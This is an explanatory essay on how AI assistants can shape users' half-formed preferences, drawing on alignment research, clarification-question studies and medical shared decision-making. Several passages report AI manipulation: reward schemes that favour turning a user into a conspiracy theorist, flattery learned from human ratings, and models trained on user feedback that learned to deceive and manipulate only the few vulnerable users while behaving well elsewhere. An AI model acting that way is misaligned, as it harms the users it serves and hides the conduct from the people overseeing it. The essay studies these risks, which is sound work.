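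| S | The possible states of the world | Which draft is on the screen |
| Θ | The person's possible states of mind, including preferences, beliefs and mood | Whether the brother favours the bicycle story, the car journey or neither |
| A | The actions open to the system | Sending a draft or asking a question |
| T | The chance that an action leads to each new state of the world and of mind | How likely a bicycle draft is to make him favour that story |
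| R_θ | The score given to a step by a person in state of mind θ | How much he likes a draft, given what he favours |

Because an action can change θ, it can also change every later score. Someone therefore has to decide which state of mind does the scoring. One natural choice is to let people judge each step as they are at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

U = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ₍H₋₁₎(step H − 1)

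Here U is the total score, θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start, θ₁ is their state of mind one step later, and H is the horizon, the number of steps that count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. Ordinary Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100. Ordinary Bob judges only the first conspiracy theory, and the man it has turned him into judges all the others:

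| Steps counted | Conspiracy theories at every step | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onward, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he didn't want that at the start. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change once and can't change back. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than the system could ever earn without it, causing that change is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

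With a short horizon, the system gains nothing from influencing Bob in the first two steps, but it can still gain from influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, a system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes readers distrust later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it, which Carroll and colleagues give as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

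### Scoring by what people wanted at the start

Another option is to let the original Bob judge everything. He would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, so the system would leave him alone.

This only works if the developers learn Bob's preferences at a good moment. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when they do, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories and to draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because the system will have kept his preferences the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought.

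Scoring an assistant by a user's initial preferences can also reward it for changing the user. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, strongly wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that scores every outcome by that initial desire would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The wedding toast raises a more basic difficulty. The model assumes that a person in any state of mind can score any step, but before the draft the brother has no view on which story is better, so his initial preferences can't determine the choice.

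### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts:

| Notion | Who judges | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It can reward changing them, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | It favours influencing Bob even when only one step counts |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | It can lock them in or make them miserable |
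| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | It gives up on improving on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | It still favours clickbait and makes the system less capable |
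| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and Derek's ambition would be a bad choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if every version of the person, by their own scores, does at least as well as they would with no AI. From those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Ordinary Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so the system must do nothing.

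Standard training on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. The comparison depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that raters start reading each answer in the same state of mind.

A better formula may not exist. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her, she is energised and wants it to nudge her every time. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob.

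### Whether being glad afterwards is enough

Bob, Diana and the brother all end up happy with what the system did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) explains that a nudge passes this test if people would approve of it afterwards, given all the evidence, plenty of time to think and no biases.

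The test gives odd results when the nudge changes what people value. In one of Pettigrew's cases, a man prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad he adopted, so the nudge passes. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't swap them for another, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

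Asking people beforehand as well would block the adoption nudge. Pettigrew argues that this stricter test also fails in some cases, and it is little help with half-formed intentions. Sunstein (2024) himself asks whether judgments before or after the nudge should count. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein considers people who had no preference beforehand and says that "what they like is a product of the nudge". The brother's approval of his toast is a poor guide for the same reason, but his regret would be more informative because it would rule a story out.

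Parfit's work suggests that satisfying a desire may do a person no good if someone else created the desire. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) distinguishes theories that define a good life by happiness, by the fulfilment of the person's desires, or by things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit then imagines giving someone a lifetime's supply of a drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain, only a strong desire for another dose every morning. Over 50 years, that person would satisfy about 18,250 extra desires. If satisfying each one made their life better, the drug would greatly improve it, which Parfit thinks is plainly false.

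One reply is to count only desires about one's life as a whole. This handles the drug example, because hardly anyone wants a life organised around injections, but it doesn't handle Bob's case, because a man who becomes a conspiracy theorist may also come to want to live as one.

The philosopher Jon Elster raises a related doubt about adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He discusses people who unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An assistant could have this effect by never offering an option. A man who sees only funny drafts of a toast might conclude that he never wanted a solemn one. Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that people's own appraisal of them should decide which ones are. His reply allows for ordinary adjustments, such as learning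 to love the town you can afford to live in. But it again relies on people's own judgment, which the system has also changed in Bob's case.

A more promising approach is to look at how the change happened, as the accounts of manipulation do. A tutor who gets a student interested in chemistry by explaining it changes what the student wants, but the student can examine the explanation. Flattery might produce the same interest without giving the student any reason for it.

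### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that preferences are constructed, and propose regulating how an AI system affects their development. They think eliminating this influence is neither possible nor desirable. They also separate the model's behavior from designers' choices about the interaction, such as which options to display, so that people can tell which of the two changed a user's preferences.

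They propose five limits on the system. It should not set people's immediate wants against their goals, identity and values. People should endorse what happened in hindsight. The system should limit how much and how quickly it changes their preferences, and it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The limit on change has a formula:

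Δ(t) = d(average preferences at step t with the AI, average preferences at step t under the baseline)

Here d measures distance, and the baseline is how the person would have developed under some other policy, such as minimal intervention. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay below a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. These limits would restrain a system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step.

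Kanwal and Tran call the framework a sketch, and they have not tested it. Their endorsement rule uses the person's preferences at the end, so Bob would pass it once he had become a conspiracy theorist, and the other limits would have to protect him. The limit on change depends on the baseline, and nobody knows which story the brother would have told without an assistant. The formula also compares averages. A system that pushed Bob towards conspiracy theories half the time and equally far in the other direction the rest of the time might not change the average.

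They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which changes count as improvements. Their proposal therefore requires designers to state the value judgments that ordinary training leaves implicit, but it doesn't specify what those judgments should be.

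### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of undue influence in about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

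A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation could have one of these effects. They used a four-level scale:

| Kind of potential | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting reality | Accurate and suitably cautious | Lets a small error pass | Supports questionable beliefs | Confirms delusions or invents facts |
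| Distorting value judgments | Helps users clarify their own values | Users sometimes ask its opinion | It becomes the judge of right and wrong | Users hand over moral judgment |
| Distorting actions | Users stay in charge | Users seek input on small decisions | Users hand over some significant decisions | Users hand over many decisions |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

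Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers estimate that this would amount to about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development.

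The action category comes closest to the wedding toast. Some users had Claude write entire romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later expressed regrets, including "it wasn't me". A single toast would probably rate as none or mild, because the scale measures whether users habitually hand over decisions. It therefore doesn't capture small influences spread across very many users.

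### Why high approval doesn't prove an incentive

Sharma and colleagues also assessed more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments, or actions each received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted or made value judgments against their own values, but the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, so low ratings are unsurprising.

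We would expect this pattern if training on approval rewarded undue influence, but it could also have other causes. Suppose some users like being told what to do and give a thumbs up 80% of the time whatever the assistant says, while everyone else does so 60% of the time. If the first group has 90% of the conversations with high potential and 10% of the others, approval will be 78% in the high-potential conversations and 62% in the rest, even though no user's rating depends on the answer. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, but they couldn't see how the same person would have rated a different answer. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation.

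A thumbs up also can't show whether the assistant satisfied a wish or created it. Bob, the conspiracy theorist, would give one too. Approval creates a training incentive only if developers train the model on it and the model's behaviour changes as a result.

The researchers tested part of this with a preference model, which scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and selected the answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. So this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised disempowering answers. But the test covered only single answers to artificial prompts, and Bob's example suggests that the incentive may only appear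 over several steps.

Williams and Carroll (2024) tested directly what models learn from user feedback by training them with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who checked 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user (0.98²⁰). Real users may respond differently from simulated ones, so the experiment shows that training on user feedback can teach manipulation, but not how often it does so in assistants people use.

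## Asking, showing and explaining instead of guessing

Before writing the toast, an assistant could ask the brother whether he wants it to be funny or sentimental, show him two short openings, or explain what guests usually expect from a brother's speech. Each of these gives him more say in the result than a guess would, but it also takes up his time and can influence what he wants.

### When a question is worth asking

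The standard rule is to ask when the expected gain from knowing the right reading is larger than the burden of the question, such as the user's time and effort. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and an answer is worth 1 if it follows the right reading and 0 otherwise. Guessing the likelier reading is worth 0.7 on average. If the burden of a question is 0.2 and the reply always reveals the right reading, asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the likelier reading had a probability of 0.9, guessing would be worth 0.9, so the assistant should guess.

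*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with a similar rule. A model scores 1 if it works out what a simulated user meant and 0 if it doesn't, and it loses points for the length of its messages and for questions that don't help. Models that were right about equally often could still differ substantially in how efficiently they reached the answer and whether they stopped asking at the right time.

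The best choice also depends on how bad a mistake is. The table keeps the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the cost of 0.2, and changes only the value of a wrong guess:

| Situation | Value of a wrong guess | Guessing | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't fix the mistake | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The user can fix it in seconds | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| An agent has bought the wrong plane ticket | −5 | −0.80 | 0.80 |

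With the plane ticket, the agent should ask even if it is 95% sure, because guessing would still be worth only 0.70. Jo and colleagues make a similar point about agents that send emails or make purchases, which may cause irreversible harm. For a toast, the rule favours guessing, because the brother can just type "make it funnier". But that assumes he notices the mistake and knows what he wants instead.

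### Training an assistant to ask better questions

Some questions are much more useful than others. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood is probably more useful.

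They define the value of a question as the best expected result after hearing the answer, minus the best expected result without it. In the example above, that is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. An assistant can't calculate this exactly for real requests, so the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. It earned a higher reward for recovering more of the missing details.

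When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same share (13.6% and 14.8%), so nearly all of the improvement came from asking better questions. When the trained model decided for itself when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered less.

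The researchers then tested both versions on 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a person looked at a photograph, described it for an image generator, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained version, people answered fewer questions (2.81 on average, compared with 4.90) and finished sooner (in 440 seconds instead of 534). Their images were also slightly closer to the photographs. But the trained version's questions were about 21 words longer.

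Asking may also protect users from defaults set by others. M R and colleagues cite an experiment in which nudges strongly influenced many models choosing between products with the same price and rating, but influenced them much less when they had an explicit profile of the user. So an agent that has asked which milk someone likes may be less likely to choose the carton the shop preselected.

Everyone in this study had a photograph in front of them, so every question about it had a right answer. This makes the study a good test for details that a user knows but forgot to type, like the brother's three-minute limit. The researchers acknowledge that people may be less sure what they want when they delegate other tasks.

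### When there is no answer to find

The rule doesn't work when the user has no view. In the first example, 0.7 and 0.3 were the chances that the user meant one thing or the other. The brother has no story in mind, so there is nothing for these probabilities to describe.

One way to apply the rule anyway is to count as right any story he would accept. Guessing is then worth 1 and asking only 0.8, so the assistant should never ask. The rule would give the assistant the most freedom over the detail where the brother is least able to check its choice.

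The assistant could instead count only the story he picks when asked, but his answer depends on the question. If the assistant asks "the bicycle or the car journey?", he will probably choose one of the two and may never think of the time his sister burned a cake. If he answers "the bicycle", the question has helped create the preference the assistant was trying to discover.

Even the order of questions can change people's answers. The Pew Research Center reports that 82% of people said Democratic leaders should work with Republican leaders, but only 71% said so when first asked whether Republican leaders should work with President Obama. CBS News once asked about the Republican politician Bob Dole after a series of questions about Bill Clinton, and a month later after a question about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% of the public viewed favourably. The results differed, and the pollsters concluded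 that some people had judged Dole by comparing him with the person they had just been asked about. Most Americans had heard of these politicians, so an assistant's questions could easily have a larger effect when they concern something the user has never considered.

### Features people must see or have explained

Another problem with asking is that people may not know enough to answer. Saracay and colleagues built CoPref, their model of users who learn what they want, around this problem. A person buying hiking boots for the first time can't say how deep the lugs on the sole should be if they don't know what lugs are. CoPref divides the features of a product by what a person needs before they can form a preference:

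| What the person needs | Example | How an assistant can help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Price or size | Ask a question |
| To see some options | Whether a film should build tension slowly | Show examples |
| To understand something technical | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain the difference |

The researchers tested this division on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, and could ask for examples or an explanation instead of answering. Everyone asked for help at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The features people needed help with varied between people, so an assistant can't use one fixed list.

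These figures show that people stated preferences after getting help, but not whether they would have stated the same ones after seeing other examples, because the researchers counted any preference that someone wrote down.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which AI agents help simulated CoPref users choose clothes, films or books. Each simulated user is based on a real person's purchases or ratings and has one target item, the last thing that person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then chooses using only the preferences they have formed by that point, and the agent succeeds if they pick the target.

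Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all of a user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to help users form their preferences. None of the five models tested got above 56% for any type of product. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with simulated users who could answer any question, but 27.7% with users who sometimes needed examples or explanations. Newer models may do better.

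The models mostly asked questions, typically six to ten per conversation. They also showed examples, but almost never explained anything. GPT-5.2 used about a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said. The models also tended to describe their examples using features the user already knew about. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Patient decision aids are based on a similar idea, explaining treatments to patients before they choose.

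CoShop is easier for assistants than real life in one important way, because a simulated user's preferences always match the target item. Seeing a red sweater can remind the user that they want a blue one, but it can't make them want red. This is closer to Plott's view that people discover preferences they already have than to the view that they construct them. Real people may also need several examples before they form a preference, or may change their minds later. So CoShop shows that these models were poor at teaching people about their options, but it can't show whether the teaching would also steer them.

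### Matching help to the user's stage

Jo and colleagues argue that asking for missing information is only part of the solution, because people often begin a task before working out its aim. They named the "Fantasia" interaction after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water for him, then falls asleep while it floods the room.

They describe three ways an assistant can go wrong like this. The first is premature execution, where it carries out a request before the user has decided what they want. For example, it might write a whole wedding toast for a brother who hasn't yet thought about what to say. The second is false satisfaction, where the result feels good at the time but doesn't serve the user's longer-term goals. The brother may be pleased to finish the toast on Tuesday, then find at the wedding that it doesn't sound like him. The third is anchoring on the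 first draft.

They think both people and companies contribute to the problem. People like quick results, find it hard to put what they know into words, and often don't realise what kinds of help they could ask for. Companies train models to give complete answers and usually offer a single text box, which encourages users to make one request and expect one result.

Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant first identify the kind of task and the stages people usually go through to complete it. It should then estimate which stage the user has reached and choose its help to fit. Someone who is still deciding what an essay is about might get questions or several possible angles, while someone with a finished outline might get a full draft. The assistant should also tell the user which stage it thinks they have reached and let them return to an earlier one.

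When the assistant isn't sure of the stage, it can ask. Jo and colleagues suggest minimising

expected cost of a mistake + λ × cost of asking

where λ is how much the developer cares about sparing users extra questions. This resembles the standard rule, but the cost of a mistake includes harm that the user suffers later. They say it is unclear how large λ should be, and that the best value may differ between users.

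They also suggest ways to measure the three failures, but these can miss people with half-formed intentions. The measure of premature execution is the product of how firmly the assistant committed to a result, how unclear the user was, and how much revision followed, so it is zero if the brother reads out the first draft unchanged. The measure of false satisfaction depends on a later fall in satisfaction, which won't happen if he has come to love the bicycle story. The measure of anchoring compares the final text with early drafts, so it would give him the same high score as someone whose first draft was exactly what they had in mind.

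Jo and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people should simply learn to write better prompts. They reply that this doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what help they need. The second is that an assistant that changes its behaviour will be hard to predict. Their answer is to have it show the user what stage it has inferred. The third is that people prefer to make little effort and may find extra steps annoying. Jo and colleagues accept that this creates a tension between ease of use and paternalism.

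They haven't built or tested this system, but they did try two existing models trained to work with users over several turns. One often wrote a polished result too early, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help.

Some evidence suggests that people want different help at different stages. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people chose between possible replies from a product recommendation system. When their needs were vague, they mostly chose questions about features. As their needs became clearer, they increasingly preferred to see specific products. This supports matching help to the stage, but the study measured which replies people preferred, and those may not be the ones that help them most. CoPref suggests that some people also need examples early on, because they can't answer questions about features they have never thought about.

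### Several drafts and the order of questions

An assistant could show the brother several drafts to compare, so that he doesn't have to describe what he wants. This only helps if the drafts are different. Suppose again that the assistant tells the bicycle story in 60% of its toasts, the car journey in 30% and the burnt cake in 10%. If it writes three drafts independently, there is about a 24% chance that all three tell the same story (0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³) and only about an 11% chance that he sees all three stories (6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1). The assistant would do better to choose three different stories on purpose.

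Even then, the assistant decides which options the brother chooses from. If it first asked "What do you remember about growing up with her?", he would choose the memories himself, though that question is harder to answer.

An assistant that serves someone else's interests can use the same power to steer the user. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model this mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation*. In their model, a user doesn't know how much they will like each item. The assistant divides the items into groups, and the user can sense only the average appeal of each group. The user chooses the most appealing group, the assistant divides that group again, and the process repeats until one item is left.

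Suppose the brother is choosing between a pan, a knife and an apron for his sister. He would value them at 6, 9 and 0 if he looked at each one carefully, and the company earns most from the pan. The assistant asks, "A pan, or something else?" He compares the pan's 6 with the average of the other two, 4.5, and takes the pan. If it had asked, "A knife, or something else?", he would have compared 9 with an average of 3 and taken the knife. His tastes are the same in both cases, and he answers both questions sensibly.

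The company doesn't know his tastes, so it can't be sure which question to ask first. Banchio and colleagues show that if it always makes its recommendations in the same order, it may earn only a tiny fraction of what it could have earned if it knew his tastes. If it chooses the order at random, with the right probabilities, it can guarantee an average of at least 1/(n − 1) of that amount, where n is the number of items (half, with three presents).

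Banchio also describes this work in an article for Bocconi University, where he compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that only randomness can guarantee a minimum of effectiveness whatever the user's tastes, and that this has implications for calls to make algorithms fully transparent. In the paper, effectiveness means how well the company meets its own goals, which could be profit or something like safety. A random order in this model is therefore the company's best way to steer people whose tastes it doesn't know, rather than a safeguard for users.

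The model also covers items that users can't see. If users don't know that other items exist and won't leave, the company does best by showing only its most profitable item. If they might leave for an unknown alternative, it does best by giving every item some chance of being shown. So knowing about other options and being able to look elsewhere protects users here.

The order of questions can matter even when nobody is selling anything. Voting advice websites ask people about political issues and match them with parties. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) notes that people tend to give early questions more weight and often skip later ones or answer them less carefully. It warns that a dishonest designer could exploit this by choosing the order.

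### What asking costs

The most obvious drawback of asking is delay. Answering ten questions before the assistant writes a toast may take the brother longer than correcting a bad draft. People also get tired of answering, which is why CoShop limits agents to 20 questions. A short list may not feel like much work, though. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 90 people answered two questions before each recommendation and rated the extra effort at 2.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers picked the best of three candidate questions each time, so an ordinary assistant's questions might be more tiresome.

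That study also found a less obvious drawback. Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered the two questions first and half got a recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements listed on the screen. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might be recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

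| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted the recommendation unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit their tastes | 19% | 11% |

As the last row shows, people had less to correct when the assistant already knew their tastes, and they felt better understood. But they also checked the recommendations less, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more in general. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Being asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves may have made them feel that the installation was settled.

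The standard rule leaves out this loss. In the first example, asking was better than guessing by 0.1. Suppose one recommendation in ten has a fault unrelated to the question, and asking makes people 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty recommendation, as in this study. If accepting one is as bad as getting the wrong reading, the extra loss from asking is 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013, and asking is still better. If it is ten times as bad, the loss is 0.13 and guessing is better. An assistant could avoid some of this loss by checking its answer more carefully on the points it has asked about, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

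Some people don't want questions. An assistant that insists on asking them makes users face a small choice each time, even users who asked it to write a toast because they didn't want to think about it. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes tests of Ditto, a system that generates interfaces for drawing out what users want. People's responses seemed to depend more on the person than on the task, and with experience people began to develop preferences about how to be asked. A new user may therefore not know how many questions they want until an assistant has asked them some.

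## Shared decision-making in medicine as a model

Doctors often have to advise people who don't yet know what they want. A woman with early breast cancer may have to choose between having the whole breast removed and having only the tumour removed, then going through weeks of radiation. If her chance of survival is the same either way, medical knowledge can't settle the choice, which depends on how much she would mind each treatment. A decision like this is called preference-sensitive because it has more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the person values.

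A patient choosing between treatments has probably never thought about the choice before. Her doctor decides which options to mention first and how to describe them, and two weeks later she may firmly want one of them. An AI assistant has a similar influence on a man who asks it for a wedding toast, but doctors have had much longer to think about theirs.

For decades, doctors usually made treatment decisions themselves. *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999) lists several reasons why people began to object, including consumerism, the women's movement and new laws on patients' rights. Researchers had also found that patients with similar problems got different treatments depending on where they lived. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) gives an English example from 2010. Some districts gave people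 with stable angina, a kind of chest pain, a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries nearly ten times as often as others did. Patients' wishes are unlikely to differ that much between districts. Mulley and colleagues think that when doctors are unsure what patients want, or what a treatment does, they tend to use whatever is available locally. Coding agents behaved similarly when they copied the nearest files.

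### One patient and four doctors

Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, wrote out what four kinds of doctor might say to the same invented patient. She is 43, recently divorced and back at work as a legal aide. Surgeons have found a 3.5 cm tumour that hasn't reached her lymph nodes. She must decide how to keep the cancer from returning in the breast and whether to have chemotherapy, whose benefit for women like her was uncertain at the time.

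| Model | What the doctor assumes about her values | What the doctor tells her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The doctor shares them | Keeping the breast is better, and a few hard months of chemotherapy are worth it | Radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | She knows them and lacks only facts | Survival figures, the conflicting evidence on chemotherapy, and a trial she could join | Whatever she picks |
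| Interpretive | They are unclear and conflict with one another | She seems to want to fight the cancer but also to keep her self-image and her time outside hospital | Radiation, no chemotherapy |
| Deliberative | Discussion can change them | She should join a chemotherapy trial, partly because it will help other women | Radiation and the trial |

Three of the doctors recommend something, and each gives different advice about chemotherapy, although the woman and the tumour are the same.

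The informative doctor avoids this problem by recommending nothing. Emanuel and Emanuel object that this works only if patients have fixed values and know them, which is often untrue. Many patients would also find such a doctor cold. The paternalistic doctor picks out the information most likely to make the patient agree and expects her to be grateful later. Emanuel and Emanuel accept this in emergencies, when waiting for consent could do lasting harm, but not as a general rule.

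The interpretive doctor comes closest to what a person with a half-formed intention needs. This doctor talks with the patient about her life, summarises what she seems to want, asks "Do I understand you?" and suggests talking again in a few days. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a woman with leukaemia who had decided against more chemotherapy, then relapsed a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. Her values were clear but now conflicted, and a doctor could help her understand the conflict.

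The weakness of this model is that doctors may unintentionally present their own values as the patient's, and a frightened patient may accept them. Like people writing with autocomplete, she then only has to decide whether she agrees with what is suggested. Even an accurate summary of her values may not determine what care she should get. *Whose voice is heard?*, which applies the four models to people planning their future psychiatric care, describes a woman who values her work highly. Based on that value, a clinician could avoid drugs that would keep her from getting up in the morning, or could quickly suggest time off so that her colleagues don't see her symptoms.

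Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that people have second-order desires, meaning desires about which desires to have, and that autonomy includes examining and changing one's desires. The doctor may therefore argue for some values over others, but only those related to the patient's health, and may not coerce the patient.

Critics reply that doctors have no special knowledge of how much health should matter compared with everything else in a person's life, and that a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor she saw. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* adds that the model may conflict with European guidance that patients should consent without pressure. Emanuel and Emanuel answer that patients already choose doctors partly for their values. For example, a pregnant woman may look for an obstetrician who doesn't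 order many tests. This is a good answer only for patients who can choose their doctor and know what the doctor thinks, and many can't.

### Team talk, option talk and decision talk

People were already using the phrase "shared decision-making" by then, but Emanuel and Emanuel thought that it often meant the informative model, with the doctor supplying the facts and the patient the values. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, tried to pin it down with four features:

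- At least two people take part, the doctor and the patient.
- Both share information.
- Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
- They agree on the treatment to carry out.

*Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999) deals with life-threatening illnesses where there are several possible treatments and a lot of uncertainty. It breaks treatment decisions into explicit steps and allows for a doctor's approach to change during a consultation.

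Some models of shared decision-making require the doctor and patient to agree on a treatment, which is contentious. *Premature consent and patient duties* describes an objection from the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who hold that a doctor can share in the thinking but only the patient can authorise a treatment.

Charles and colleagues described what a shared decision is, but doctors also needed to know what to say. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) proposed three kinds of talk that help a patient move from an initial preference to an informed one. *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) revised them into the current version.

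In team talk, the doctor explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. The suggested script is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." In option talk, the doctor compares the alternatives, including their harms and benefits. In decision talk, the doctor asks what matters most to the patient and helps her reach a decision that fits. The doctor can move between the three and may spread them over several visits.

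The 2017 version came out of a consultation with 19 experts, 153 people interested in the subject and 316 practising doctors. Fifty-nine percent of the doctors agreed that the model could be helpful in practice, but only 22% of those invited had replied, and the survey did not measure whether patients did better with the model.

### What doctors think patients want

Team talk is necessary because doctors often misjudge patients' preferences. Mulley and colleagues report that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, but only 59% did.

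*Patients' preferences matter* (2012), the longer report behind the article, expresses the point as an equation:

T = f(D_M, D_P)

The right treatment (T) depends on both the medical diagnosis (D_M) and the preference diagnosis (D_P), which is the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. Mulley and colleagues illustrate this with two invented women who both have breast surgery they didn't need. Linda never had cancer, because someone had mixed up her test results. The hospital investigates at once, and she considers suing. Susan does have cancer, but she is 78 and has heart failure. After her mastectomy she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises she would have done the same, but she tells no one and nobody investigates. Mulley and colleagues call this a silent misdiagnosis.

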